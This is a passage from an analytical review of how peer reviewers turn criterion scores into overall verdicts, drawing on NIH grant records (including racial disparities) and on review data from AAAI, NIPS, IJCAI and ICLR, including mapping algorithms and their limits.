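The problem remains on real review forms, which use whole numbers and so don't allow a 5.9. If reviewer 1's honest criterion score were 6, paper B would again get a 4, and reporting a 7 instead would raise paper B's score to 8. An honest change of mind or a slip would have the same effect. Barceló and colleagues point out that a small random error in one paper's criterion scores can also change the result of an unrelated paper, because both papers help to determine the same mapping. This is a defect in a method meant to make peer review less arbitrary.

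But they prove only that such cases exist, and do not estimate how often these would arise among thousands of real reviews. They also acknowledge that the failures appear with a single criterion, so they result from this particular method rather than the general difficulty of combining criteria. Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem still holds in the setting where they proved it. Outside that setting, p = q = 1 still satisfies the restated versions of consensus and efficiency, but a conference cannot rely on it to resist manipulation. The risk is smaller if the conference uses the mapping only to flag reviews for a closer look, as the AAAI 2022 organizers did, than if it uses the mapping to replace reviewers' scores automatically.

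Barceló and colleagues also sketch an alternative that restricts the mapping to weighted sums. It fits a weighted sum to each reviewer's scores, combines the weights into one set, and applies them to the paper's combined criterion scores. For finite p and q above 1, this method is continuous, and it satisfies consistency if every criterion matters to at least one reviewer. It is not strategyproof. It also no longer satisfies consensus, because a weighted sum cannot always reproduce scores that everyone agrees on. For instance, if all reviewers apply a minimum rule, no single set of weights will match their scores.

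It also needs more data than most reviewers provide. With ICLR's three criteria, each reviewer's weighted sum has three weights and a constant to estimate. A typical reviewer there writes about four reviews, which is barely enough to estimate these and leaves no data to check whether a weighted sum describes the reviewer.

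## Grant review records: which criteria drive the overall score

NIH lets reviewers decide how to weigh its criteria, but its records show how much weight they give each one on average. With enough applications, a regression can estimate how much the overall score changes when one criterion score changes by a point and the others stay the same.

### The average weights

*How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) is the largest of these studies. It covers 123,707 applications for the R01, NIH's main research grant, from fiscal years 2010 to 2013. The researchers averaged the assigned reviewers' scores on each criterion for each application. They then fitted a regression to the 71,651 applications that panels discussed, since the rest have no final overall score. Criterion scores run from 1 to 9 and final overall scores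 from 10 to 90. Lower is better on both scales, so a positive coefficient means that a better criterion score goes with a better overall score.

Erosheva and colleagues later fitted a similar model to a sample of individual reviewers' preliminary scores from 2014 to 2016, where the overall score also runs from 1 to 9. Their coefficients should therefore be about a tenth as large:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score (Eblen and colleagues) | Coefficient, 10-to-90 scale (Eblen and colleagues) | Coefficient, 1-to-9 scale (Erosheva and colleagues) |
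|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.84 | 7.6 | 0.61 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 3.4 | 0.25 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Environment | 0.44 | -0.2 | 0.02 |

Approach has about 58% of the total weight in both studies, and significance has about a quarter. The agreement is reassuring because the studies measure different things. Eblen and colleagues compare about three people's criterion scores with the whole panel's vote after discussion, while Erosheva and colleagues compare two sets of scores that the same person entered before the meeting.

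Applications with better environment scores tend to get better overall scores (the correlation is 0.44), but they also tend to score better on everything else. Once the model accounts for that, environment has almost no effect. Its coefficient of -0.2 is only 0.02 points on the reviewer's own scale, and it differs reliably from zero only because the sample is so large. The negative coefficient therefore doesn't mean that reviewers punish applicants for having good laboratories.

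The criterion scores explain 74.8% of the variation in overall scores. Adding many facts about the applicant, the institution and the application raises this only to 75.7%, though those facts alone explain 16.9%. Differences between review panels account for about 4% of the variation that the criterion scores leave unexplained.

Some of those facts still make a small difference to the overall score. Among applications with the same criterion scores and other measured characteristics, those from early-career investigators scored 1.2 points better overall than those from experienced investigators, and first resubmissions scored 1.3 points better than new submissions. Such differences would be commensuration bias under Heesen's definition. Eblen and colleagues attribute the early-career advantage to NIH's policy of supporting new investigators.

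The same ranking of criteria appears in funding decisions. A one-point improvement in the approach score multiplied the odds of funding by 6.2, compared with 2.1 for significance and 1.5 for innovation. A model using the criterion scores predicted the funding outcome correctly for 89.3% of applications, but predicting that every application would fail would have been correct for about 81%. A better test is the share of successful applications the model identified, which was 66%.

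### Why approach and significance do more together

Eblen and colleagues also found an interaction between approach and significance, which means that the value of a point on one depends on the score for the other. The model's intercept of 35.8 is almost the same as the average overall score, which implies that they measured each criterion from its average. If a is how far an application's approach score lies above the average and s is the same for significance, then for an application that is average on the other criteria:

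overall = 35.8 + 7.6a + 3.4s − 0.8as

The last term is the interaction. Without it, the model would be an ordinary weighted sum. The table shows how far the overall score moves from 35.8 when each of the two scores is one point better or worse than average:

| Approach | Significance | Weighted sum alone | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 1 point better | -11.0 | -11.8 |
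| 1 point better | 1 point worse | -4.2 | -3.4 |
| 1 point worse | 1 point better | +4.2 | +5.0 |
| 1 point worse | 1 point worse | +11.0 | +10.2 |

Applications with uneven criterion scores do slightly worse overall than a weighted sum would predict, and those with even scores do slightly better. The effect grows towards the ends of the scale. Panels give less credit for an important question when they doubt the methods. A one-point improvement in significance improves the overall score by 3.4 + 1.6 = 5.0 points when the approach score is two points better than average, but by only 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8 points when it is two points worse.

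NIH defines overall impact as the likelihood of a powerful influence on the field, which gives a reason to expect this. In archived guidance, NIH tells reviewers to judge the likelihood mainly from the investigators, approach and environment, and the influence mainly from significance and innovation. A reviewer estimating expected influence would multiply the two, so a high value on one would add little if the other were low. A reviewer who leans towards the minimum rule would produce a similar interaction, so the regression doesn't show which method reviewers use. Either way, a weighted sum approximates the overall score well for applications near the average and less well for those with very uneven scores.

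### Other NIH records

Earlier analyses found the same order. Lee cites figures that NIH's Sally Rockey published in 2011, from 32,546 applications in fiscal year 2010. A one-point difference in the approach score was associated with a 6.7-point difference in the overall score, compared with 1.4 points for innovation. In a footnote, Lee finds the 6.7 awkward because overall scores run only from 1 to 9, and suggests that reviewers may be using a narrow part of the scale. The simpler explanation is that Rockey used final scores, which NIH multiplies by ten. On that 10-to-90 scale, 6.7 is close to the 7.6 that Eblen and colleagues found.

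The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of NIH, analyzed its own applications as soon as the new scores came in. NIGMS's *More on Criterion Scores* (2010) reports that the approach score alone had a correlation of 0.74 with the overall score in a sample of 360 R01 applications. The best weighted combination of all five criteria reached only 0.78. Jeremy Berg, then the institute's director, found the same trends in 32,608 applications from across NIH, with no significant differences between the 24 institutes and centers that fund research.

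In a 2015 study that Eblen and colleagues discuss, Mark Lindner and colleagues explained 77.7% of the variation in overall scores and concluded that all five criteria were important contributors. This is compatible with Eblen and colleagues' emphasis on approach. Every criterion correlates with the overall score, so each is informative on its own, but far fewer add much once you know the approach score.

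NIH's K99/R00 award has different criteria, so it offers a partial test of whether the pattern depends on the R01 form. The award helps postdoctoral researchers move to independent posts. Reviewers score the candidate, the career development plan, the research plan, the mentors and the environment. The overall score should reflect how likely the award is to help the candidate build an independent career, so one might expect the candidate's score to matter most. But Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award*, found that the research plan was the best predictor in applications from 2010 to 2017:

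| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Share of variation explained by this criterion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan | 0.78 | 62% |
| Candidate | 0.65 | 42% |
| Career development plan | 0.63 | 40% |
| Mentors | 0.55 | 31% |
| Environment | 0.49 | 24% |

Schmidt and colleagues ran a separate regression for each criterion, so their results don't show how much the research plan adds once the other scores are known. But the research plan correlates with the other four criteria at only 0.36 to 0.46, whereas approach correlates with the other R01 criteria at 0.57 to 0.72. Overlap with other criteria is therefore less likely to explain the research plan's lead.

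They also found that every discussed application with an average research plan score between 1 and 2 had an overall score of 30 or better, whatever its other scores. That was usually good enough for funding. A perfect 1 on any other criterion did not guarantee an overall score that good. This looks like a gate in reverse, where a high enough score on one criterion secures a good verdict, but it is uncertain whether that would hold for an application with a serious weakness elsewhere. Reviewers rated most applicants' mentors and environments as excellent, so few strong research plans would have come with such a weakness.

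### Race and the criterion scores

Erosheva and colleagues asked whether reviewers combine criterion scores in a way that disadvantages black applicants. Psychological research had suggested that evaluators who are free to decide how much each criterion counts can favor people from groups they prefer. If so, a black and a white applicant could both get fair criterion scores and still get different overall scores.

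From 2014 to 2016, NIH funded 10.2% of applications from black investigators and 18.5% of those from white investigators. Erosheva and colleagues matched 890 applications from black investigators with 1,676 from white investigators by area of science, whether the project was new or a renewal, and whether the application was a first submission or a resubmission. The matched investigators also had the same gender, ethnicity, career stage and type of degree, and their institutions received similar amounts of NIH funding. The gap was smaller in the matched groups, with award rates of 11.57% for black investigators and 15.39% for white investigators.

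They then analyzed 7,471 preliminary reviews of these applications. They preferred preliminary scores because each set comes from one reviewer, while final scores also reflect what other panel members said. The table shows how much worse the average overall score was for black applicants, on the 1-to-9 scale, as the model took more into account:

| What the model takes into account | Remaining gap |
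|---|---|
| Area of science, panel, institute, reviewer and applicant | 0.466 |
| The same, plus characteristics of the applicant and application | 0.350 |
| Area of science, panel, institute, reviewer and applicant, plus criterion scores | 0.010 |
| All of these | 0.014 |

A difference of 0.3 points can affect funding, because NIH typically funds only 10 to 20% of applications and a final score 0.3 points worse would move an application from the 15th percentile to about the 20th. The gap of 0.010 is too small to matter in practice.

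Only the weight on approach differed reliably by race, with each point worsening the overall score by 0.041 points more for black applicants than for white ones. The estimates for significance and innovation went the other way, but neither met the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. Erosheva and colleagues apply the model to two unusual but real combinations of scores. For a proposal that scored 1 for significance, 2 for innovation and 5 for approach, the model predicts an overall score 0.12 points worse for a black applicant than for a white one. For a proposal that scored 5, 5 and 2, it predicts a score 0.20 points better for the black applicant. Most applications have more even scores, so the differences in weights largely cancel out, and their average effect is 0.004 points.

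The disparity was already in the criterion scores, where Black applicants had worse averages on all five criteria, even after matching. The difference was largest for approach, where they averaged 4.75, compared with 4.12 for a random sample of white applicants. With a weight of about 0.6, that difference alone would produce a gap of nearly 0.4 points in the overall score. The overall scores could therefore reflect the whole disparity even if reviewers combined the criterion scores in the same way for every applicant.

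Psychologists had recommended scoring against set criteria to reduce bias by directing attention to merit. NIH's records can't show whether its criterion scores did this, because there are no comparable scores from before 2009. They do show that the scores didn't remove the racial gap. Erosheva and colleagues write that the criterion scores "absorb rather than mitigate" it. Auditors could therefore miss such a gap if they only check whether people with equal criterion scores get equal verdicts. NIH would nearly pass that test, even though its black applicants are much less likely to get funding.

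Criterion scores also account for overall scores a little less completely after discussion. Erosheva and colleagues compared black applicants with the random sample of white applicants and found that a gap of 0.163 points remained in final overall scores after accounting for final criterion scores. In the matched sample, the remaining gap was 0.047 points and could have been due to chance. Eblen and colleagues also found a small gap of 0.6 points on the 10-to-90 scale.

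None of this explains why black applicants get worse criterion scores. Reviewers may be biased, they may give low priority to the topics some black investigators choose, or black investigators may have had less mentoring and smaller networks throughout their careers. More than one of these could be true. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) describes two experiments on reviewer bias, with conflicting results. One used 1,200 applications, a third of them from black investigators, and found that hiding applicants' identities halved the gap in preliminary overall scores. The other changed the names on 48 otherwise identical applications so that reviewers would perceive the applicant as black or white, and found little or no difference.

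Preliminary scores matter because they largely determine which applications a panel discusses, and Eblen and colleagues found that in four years NIH funded only one application that had not been discussed. Prakash and colleagues found that panels discussed 56.4% of applications from white investigators and 43.9% of those from black investigators. They estimated that almost none of this disparity would remain if black applicants had the same distribution of preliminary overall scores as white applicants within the same panel and area of science. Equalizing career stage, type of degree and the institution's funding made little difference. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the preliminary score and the decision to discuss an application, which the data can't confirm.

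### What the regressions cannot show

The criteria overlap too much for the coefficients to show how much weight reviewers give each one. Squaring the correlations in Eblen and colleagues gives the share of variation in the overall score that each criterion explains on its own: 71% for approach, 46% for significance, 37% for innovation, 28% for investigators and 19% for environment. These add up to 201% because the criteria mostly explain the same variation. All five together explain only about four percentage points more than approach does alone.

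Berg found much the same thing using principal component analysis, a method that looks for the combinations of scores that vary most. Across 654 NIGMS applications, one component accounted for 72% of the variance, so applications mostly differed in being better or worse on all criteria. This could be because strong scientists write applications that are strong in every respect, or because of a halo effect, where a reviewer's general impression affects all five scores. Eblen and colleagues found that the overlap between scores didn't make their coefficients imprecise. But if there is a halo effect, even precise coefficients can be misleading, because they show which score follows the reviewer's general impression most closely.

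Random error in the scores can also distort the coefficients. If reviewers judge approach fairly consistently but are mostly guessing about innovation, the regression will understate how much they care about innovation and, because the two scores correlate, overstate how much they care about approach. The small coefficient for innovation may therefore partly reflect how hard innovation is to score.

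Scores on some criteria also vary little. Half of all applications had average approach scores within a range of 2.0 points, with a median of 4.3. For investigators and environment, the equivalent range was only 1.0 point, with a median of 2.0. Suppose every reviewer would reject a project from an institution without the necessary equipment. That requirement would be a very important gate, but if almost every applicant has the equipment, it would almost never lead to a rejection, and environment would appear to hardly matter in the regression. Restricting the analysis to discussed applications makes this worse, because reviewers have already screened out many of the applications with serious flaws.

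The coefficients also average over projects that reviewers are supposed to treat differently. NIGMS gives the example of a project to build a shared resource for other scientists, where a lot of innovation may even be undesirable. If innovation matters greatly for a third of projects and not at all for the rest, its coefficient will be small, as if it mattered a little for all of them.

Reviewers may also choose the overall score first. In *Scoring & Summary Statements*, one NIH institute tells applicants that the overall score is a "gestalt" and can't be derived from its parts. When reviewers first used the new form, Tony Hazbun, a panel member from Purdue University, told The Scientist that most of the confusion came from an overall rating that was related to the subscores but not completely determined by them. A reviewer in that position might reasonably decide what the application deserves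 and then choose criterion scores to support the decision.

A regression could not detect whether reviewers chose the overall score first and fitted the criterion scores to it. Suppose they did, and their overall scores had a variance of 2. They then set each criterion score by adding an independent random deviation to the overall score, with a variance of 0.5 for approach and 1 for significance. Neither criterion would affect the overall score, but a regression of the overall score on both would give approach a coefficient of 2/3.5 = 0.57 and significance a coefficient of 1/3.5 = 0.29. These are close to the 0.61 and 0.25 that Erosheva and colleagues found in real reviews. Approach would have the larger coefficient only because reviewers kept its score closer to the overall score, perhaps because flaws in the methods are the easiest way to justify a low overall score.

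The same possibility affects the findings on race. If a reviewer formed a biased overall impression and then chose criterion scores to fit it, the criterion scores would account for the whole racial gap, as they do in the data. Erosheva and colleagues say that they report associations and do not assume that reviewers score the criteria first. Their result is evidence against the idea that reviewers score the criteria fairly and then combine the scores unfairly, but it doesn't show that any bias begins with the judgment of each criterion.

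After a panel discussion, reviewers sometimes choose the overall score first, since NIH asks those who change it to update their criterion scores to match. But Erosheva and colleagues found that only 43% of those who changed the overall score recorded any change to the criterion scores. In the study, reviewers changed both kinds of score in 20% of post-discussion reviews, only the overall score in 27%, only criterion scores in 4%, and neither in 49%.

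When reviewers change only the overall score, their criterion scores may no longer explain it. This can weaken the fit between the two, while updating the criterion scores as well makes the fit artificially close. The 74.8% in Eblen and colleagues' study reflects both effects, so it could be higher or lower than the figure for reviewers' independent judgments. Preliminary scores avoid this problem, and criterion scores still account for most of the variation in preliminary overall scores, though they leave some differences between reviewers unexplained. But even preliminary scores don't show which number the reviewer wrote down first.

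### What panel members describe

Interviews and observation can show differences that an average hides. Lee draws on two such studies. The sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of funding panels for a 2009 book, and Liv Langfeldt studied panels at the Research Council of Norway in 2001. Both found that reviewers with identical instructions can weight the criteria differently, and that the weights can change with context. This is compatible with the stable averages at NIH. If some reviewers care most about significance and others about methods, a large sample will give similar average weights every year, but an applicant's result may depend on who reads the application.

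Interviews can also reveal links between criteria that a regression treats as separate. Lee cites a 2012 study by Terttu Luukkonen, who interviewed reviewers at the European Research Council, which funds "frontier" research. Their ideas about frontier research made it harder for such proposals to look methodologically rigorous. NIH reviewers made a similar link in the survey of 288 that Lee also cites. Suppose a proposal with otherwise average scores did two points better on innovation and one point worse on approach. Using the coefficients from Eblen and colleagues, its overall score would improve by 2.8 points for innovation and worsen by 7.6 for approach, a net loss of 4.8. A regression holds approach constant when it estimates the effect of innovation, so the estimate leaves out this indirect effect.

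Reviewers may not know or admit how they reach their verdicts, so interviews are no better than regressions at establishing what caused a particular score. Interviews are most useful for suggesting patterns to look for in a larger set of reviews.

### The 2025 framework

NIH has since changed the review form used for all these records. Under its simplified framework of January 2025, reviewers still score importance (significance and innovation) and rigor, but no longer score investigators and environment. They only judge whether expertise and resources are appropriate, and must explain any gaps. NIH still tells reviewers to consider all three factors in the overall score.

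NIH wanted to simplify reviewers' work and reduce the influence of reputation. It couldn't drop investigators and environment entirely because federal regulations require reviewers to evaluate both, according to training slides from the University of Kentucky. Judging by the old records, removing these two scores should lose little information, because together they had less than a tenth of the total weight and most applicants did well on both.

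The guidance that the importance score should limit the overall score departs further from what reviewers used to do. In the study of race, one proposal with an unusual combination of scores got 1 for significance, 2 for innovation and 5 for approach, and another got 5, 5 and 2. Under the average weights that Erosheva and colleagues found, the second proposal's overall score would be better by about half a point, because its better approach score outweighs its worse scores on the other two criteria. Under the new guidance, its importance score would presumably be 5, so its overall score could be no better than 5, while the first proposal would face no such limit.

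But such cases are rare. The average application in Eblen and colleagues' data scored 3.1 for significance and 4.3 for approach, so approach was usually weaker. Limiting the overall score by importance wouldn't affect an application like that, because weaknesses in its methods would already keep the overall score worse than 3. The new rule mainly affects well-designed studies of questions that reviewers consider unimportant. NIH could check whether reviewers follow it by counting the reviews in which the overall score is better than the importance score.

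Prakash and colleagues tried to predict how the new form would affect the racial disparity in whether panels discuss an application. They had no data from the new form, so they converted the old investigator and environment scores from 2014 to 2016 into yes-or-no judgments. They counted scores up to a cutoff as appropriate, which they treated as a 1, and worse scores as gaps, which they treated as a 5. Since nobody knows which scores reviewers would consider appropriate, they tried several cutoffs.

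They also ran the simulation under two assumptions about how reviewers work. The first was that reviewers judge all the criteria in parallel, as NIH's documents imply. The disparity then hardly changed, because investigator and environment scores had little effect on selection once the model included the other criteria. The second, which they call "normatively backwards", was that reviewers settle on an overall score before they score approach. The disparity then depended somewhat on which investigator scores counted as appropriate. It was largest when only scores of 1 or 2 did, since most white applicants had such scores and many fewer black applicants did. But no realistic cutoff changed the disparity substantially, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that the new framework is unlikely to reduce it much.

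The simulation leaves out the reform's merger of significance and innovation because there was no clear way to convert two old scores into one new one. It also relies on scores from reviewers who were grading each investigator on a nine-point scale. If grading a famous investigator made those reviewers more generous about the methods, removing that grade might change the scores for rigor, and the old data can't show whether it would.

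## Conference review records: estimating the reviewers' shared mapping

Large computer science conferences collect thousands of reviews on a single form within a few weeks, and some publish the results. Some organizers have dictated the mapping from criterion scores to a verdict, some have left it to the area chairs, and some have estimated it from the reviews.

### A mapping set by rule

The program chairs of AAAI 2013 dictated how reviewers should turn criterion scores into an overall verdict. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the chairs wanted "exciting but imperfect papers" ranked above "safe but solid" ones. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 on eight criteria: technical quality, experiments, formal analysis, novelty of the question, novelty of the solution, clarity, likely impact and breadth of interest.

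The rule for a "strong accept" (a 5 or 6 on any criterion and no 1 on any) disqualified any paper with a 1 and then did the opposite of a minimum rule, counting only the best score. A paper with a 5 for clarity and a 2 for everything else qualified with an average below 2.4, while a paper with a 4 on all eight criteria did not. The rule was also generous. Of the 390,625 ways to score a paper without giving a 1, all but 6,561 include a 5 or 6, so over 98% led to a strong accept. The share of actual papers that qualified would have been lower, because reviewers give middling scores more often than extreme ones, but each paper had eight chances to earn a 5 or 6.

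Many reviewers ignored the rule, though Noothigattu and colleagues don't give a count. Even a count could miss reviewers who disagreed with the rule but didn't break it. A reviewer who thought a clear but dull paper deserved rejection could lower its clarity score from 5 to 4 and then reject it within the rule, which would make a disagreement about the mapping look like a disagreement about clarity.

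In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) drew ten common criteria from thirteen sets of reviewer guidelines. They argue that no explicit rule links the criteria to recommendations, or recommendations to decisions.

### Criterion scores without an overall score

The organizers of NIPS 2016, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, dropped the overall score from 1 to 10 that reviewers had previously given each paper. According to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017), reviewers instead scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, and could also flag a "fatal flaw". Area chairs combined the scores, so that reviewers evaluated papers and chairs made decisions.

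All four scales had the same anchors, which referred to the verdict. A 3 meant good enough for a poster (the top 30% of submissions), a 4 good enough for a talk (the top 3%), and a 5 good enough for an award (the top 0.1%). Anchors like these might make criteria comparable if reviewers used them as written, but these reviewers didn't. They gave a 3 or better in 55% of scores for technical quality and 65% for clarity, when the anchors called for 30% for both. An unusually strong set of papers could explain this if reviewers went by the word "poster", but not if they went by the percentages. Either way, a 3 was easier to get for clarity than for technical quality.

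Before the decisions came out, the organizers also asked reviewers to rank all the papers they had reviewed, and 2,189 did so. These rankings show each reviewer's overall judgment of the papers. Comparing two papers by the median of the reviewer's four scores for each gave the same order as the ranking in about 90% of cases, so even this crude rule recovers most of a reviewer's preferences.

In 55 pairs of reviews, a reviewer scored one paper higher than another on all four criteria but ranked it lower, which no monotone mapping allows. That is few for a conference with 13,674 reviews, so it is only weak evidence against the assumption that reviewers' mappings are monotone. In 349 cases, a reviewer ranked a paper with a fatal flaw above one without, which would never happen if a fatal flaw worked as a gate.

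Shah and colleagues doubt that reviewers had forgotten the papers, because the rankings otherwise fit the scores well. They suggest either these reviewers did a poor job or the form lacked the criteria they needed. A reviewer might also reasonably prefer a flawed paper with an important idea to a correct one with nothing new. Shah and colleagues recommend that conferences detect such reversals automatically and ask the reviewer to explain.

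At ACL 2017, a computational linguistics conference, reviewers did give an overall recommendation. In *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) found that this recommendation correlated most strongly with substance (the amount of work in the paper) and with clarity (0.42). Its correlation with soundness was only 0.01. As with the environment score at NIH, soundness could still be a strict requirement that most papers met, since its scores averaged about 4 out of 5.

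### Learning the mapping from IJCAI 2017

Noothigattu and colleagues tried their method, with p = q = 1, on reviews from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). They had permission to use 9,197 reviews, written by 1,725 reviewers about 2,380 papers. Reviewers scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10, and gave an overall score on the same scale. Noothigattu and colleagues replaced each overall score with the fitted one, took the median for each paper and counted the top 27.27% as accepted, the same share of these papers that IJCAI had accepted.

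Of the papers this procedure selected, 79.2% were among the 649 that IJCAI accepted. The procedure therefore replaced about 135 accepted papers with 135 rejected ones, changing about 11% of all decisions.

The shared mapping is only one possible reason for these changes. IJCAI's decisions also reflected discussion and the judgment of the people in charge, which the procedure leaves out. Applying the same median and cutoff to the reviewers' original overall scores would have isolated the effect of the mapping. The selection also depends on technical choices, since using p = q = 3 instead of 1 gives a set of papers that overlaps the original selection by only 82.1%. The number of reviews matters more than this choice. When Noothigattu and colleagues kept one random review per paper and refitted the mapping, the overlap with the selection based on all the reviews was about 60%.

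To see the shape of the mapping, they varied two criteria at a time and held the other three at their most common scores. Technical quality and significance had strong, nearly linear effects on the overall score. Writing and relevance mattered only at the extremes. Very bad writing lowered the score, and excellent writing raised it. A single weight for writing would therefore be too high for most papers and too low for the worst ones.

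On average, a reviewer's overall scores were 0.47 points away from the fitted mapping. This figure probably understates how much reviewers differed. The form allows 100,000 combinations of criterion scores, so many of the combinations in the data must come from very few reviews. When few other reviews have similar criterion scores, a flexible mapping can pass close to a review even if the reviewer's priorities were unusual.

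The organizers of AAAI 2022 used the method more cautiously. They used it to "identify reviews with significant commensuration bias," according to a survey of research on peer review quoted by Barceló and colleagues. Kitch and Shah write that when reviews are flagged as unusual, program chairs alert the area chairs handling them, so that the area chairs can watch those reviews more closely. Neither paper reports how many reviews were flagged or what the area chairs decided about them.

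### Kitch and Shah's algorithm

Noothigattu and colleagues chose their mapping to satisfy axioms, whereas Kitch and Shah looked for the one that best predicts overall scores. They worry that researchers usually assume a weighted sum without checking. A weighted sum imposes constraints that reviewers may not follow. If it ranks a paper with 1 for soundness and 2 for contribution above one with those scores reversed, it must also rank a paper with 3 for soundness and 4 for contribution above one with those scores reversed.

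Kitch and Shah prove that fitting a weighted sum to reviewers who use some other rule can also misrepresent what they value. Suppose reviewers give a paper an overall 1 if it is both sound and novel, and a 0 otherwise. In a sample of 45 papers, 10 are both, 20 are only sound, 5 are only novel and 10 are neither. An ordinary regression gives novelty a coefficient of 0.67 and soundness 0.33, although the rule treats them identically. The coefficients differ only because more papers are sound than novel. The regressions on NIH's records could mislead in the same way, since far more applications have excellent environments than excellent approaches.

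Monotone regression avoids this by fitting a separate overall score to each set of criterion scores. It keeps the fitted scores as close as possible to the reviewers' overall scores while never giving a better set a lower score. If reviews with scores of 2, 2 and 2 average 4.2 overall, and an equal number with 2, 2 and 3 average 4.0, both sets get 4.1. With few reviews, however, the fitted scores follow random variation. A weighted sum is steadier because every review helps to estimate the same few weights.

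Kitch and Shah's algorithm finds a compromise. It looks for a monotone mapping f and a linear mapping g (a weighted sum plus a constant) that together minimize

average of (f(x) − y)² over all reviews + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all sets of criterion scores in the data

Here x is a review's criterion scores and y is its overall score. The first part measures how badly f fits the reviews, and the second penalizes f for differing from a weighted sum, g. When λ is 0, this is plain monotone regression. As λ grows, f moves closer to g, and an infinite λ makes f linear.

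Suppose reviews with a certain set of criterion scores have an average overall score of 4, while g gives that set a 5. If all sets are equally common and the monotone constraint has no effect here, f gives the set (4 + 5λ)/(1 + λ), which is 4 when λ is 0, 4.5 when λ is 1, and 4.75 when λ is 3. A rare set moves further towards g's value than a common one because it has fewer reviews to weigh against g.

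The algorithm chooses λ by cross-validation. For each of 20 values of λ, from 0 to infinity, it fits a mapping to a random three-quarters of the reviews and measures the mapping's squared error on the remaining quarter. It then picks the λ with the smallest error and fits the mapping again using all the reviews. When λ is finite, the algorithm assigns any combination of criterion scores that no reviewer gave the midpoint of the range that the monotone constraint allows.

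Kitch and Shah prove that the algorithm does almost as well as linear regression when the true mapping is linear. For any other monotone mapping, its error shrinks towards zero as reviews accumulate, provided that every combination of scores sometimes occurs. In simulations with two criteria and a weighted version of the minimum rule, linear regression's error was 1.2 times the algorithm's with 50 reviews and over 13 times with 1,000.

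### What ICLR 2026 reviewers valued

They applied the algorithm to 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions to ICLR 2026. The review form allows only 64 combinations of criterion scores, so each combination has nearly 1,200 reviews on average, far better coverage than at IJCAI.

Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation. Kitch and Shah calculated these shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. For each criterion, they measured how much adding it improved the prediction, averaged over every order in which the criteria could be added. Two criteria that carry the same information split the credit for it.

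At NIH, by contrast, the approach score predicted the overall score best, possibly because a grant application describes work that may still fail, so its methods are the main source of doubt, while a paper already has results. But "contribution" is also a broad word, and reviewers may treat it as another name for the paper's overall merit. If so, its close fit with the overall rating is weak evidence of their priorities.

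The effect of one more point on a criterion also depended on the paper's other scores. The extra point raised the fitted overall rating by about 0.4 points when the other criteria had scores of 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4. Under a weighted sum, the two increases would be equal. The NIH records show a similar interaction between approach and significance.

This could mean that reviewers see little use in a clear account of a weak idea, or it could come from how they use the rating scale. If reviewers add up the criteria but hesitate to give a 0 or 2, they rate weak papers within a narrow range, and a point of improvement in a weak paper will seem to add less. Each reviewer would still rank papers in the same order as a weighted sum does. Kitch and Shah's comparison of their mapping with a plain weighted sum doesn't separate these explanations.

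Cross-validation chose a λ of 0, and the linear mapping predicted the held-out reviews worst of all 20 candidates. Kitch and Shah conclude that ICLR reviewers reliably depart from a weighted sum. But being worst of 20 doesn't mean being much worse. With so many reviews, even a slight departure from a straight line can make the most flexible mapping win. Their results for earlier years, when ICLR used somewhat different forms, show how small the difference can be:

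| ICLR year | Reviews | Squared error, weighted sum | Squared error, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,212 | 1.518 | 1.491 |
| 2024 | 28,028 | 1.531 | 1.462 |
| 2025 | 46,748 | 1.280 | 1.257 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In 2025, the typical error was about 1.13 points for a weighted sum and 1.12 for the algorithm. A weighted sum therefore predicts a typical rating well enough, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much an extra point on a criterion raises the overall rating of a very weak or very strong paper.

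Most of the error would remain whichever method was used. Kitch and Shah estimated how much would be left if they fitted the best possible monotone mapping to the test reviews themselves. For 2025, it was only 0.007 less than the algorithm's error of 1.257. Even when reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, their overall ratings typically differ from the average rating for those scores by about 1.1 points, and no shared mapping can remove that difference.

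### How far reviews depart from the shared mapping

Kitch and Shah measured the commensuration bias of each ICLR 2026 review, meaning the gap between its overall rating and the rating the shared mapping implies. The median gap was about 0.8 points on the 0-to-10 scale, and the mean was about 0.9. The gap exceeded 3 points in 1% of reviews and 4 points in 0.1%.

Part of the typical gap comes from rounding. The shared mapping can give any value, but ICLR's reviewers could only enter even numbers. Suppose every reviewer thinks a certain set of criterion scores deserves a 5, and half enter a 4 while the rest enter a 6. The mapping gives 5, so every review has a gap of 1, although the reviewers agree completely. If the fitted ratings were spread evenly and every reviewer chose the nearest permitted number, the average gap would be 0.5, which is over half of the observed average. Rounding can't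 explain gaps of 3 or 4 points, so the measure is more useful for finding extreme reviews than for judging ordinary ones.

The criterion scores lose information too. A 3 for soundness covers everything from a paper that nearly earned a 4 to one that nearly got a 2. A reviewer could therefore give two papers identical criterion scores and sensibly rate one 6 overall and the other 8.

A reviewer may also share a mapping with close colleagues but not with the whole conference. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest fitting separate mappings for groups such as theoretical and applied researchers, but leave open how to do this efficiently. Kitch and Shah offer weak evidence that such groups exist, using data from a contest to design an arm for a NASA robot. The mapping fitted to evaluators with expertise in both robotics and aerospace had a squared error of 0.41 on that group's verdicts, compared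 with 0.85 for the mapping fitted to all evaluators on everyone's verdicts. However, the experts supplied only 89 evaluations, and the form had 49 possible pairs of criterion scores, so a flexible mapping would fit their verdicts closely even if the experts disagreed with each other.

### Would 16% of decisions change?

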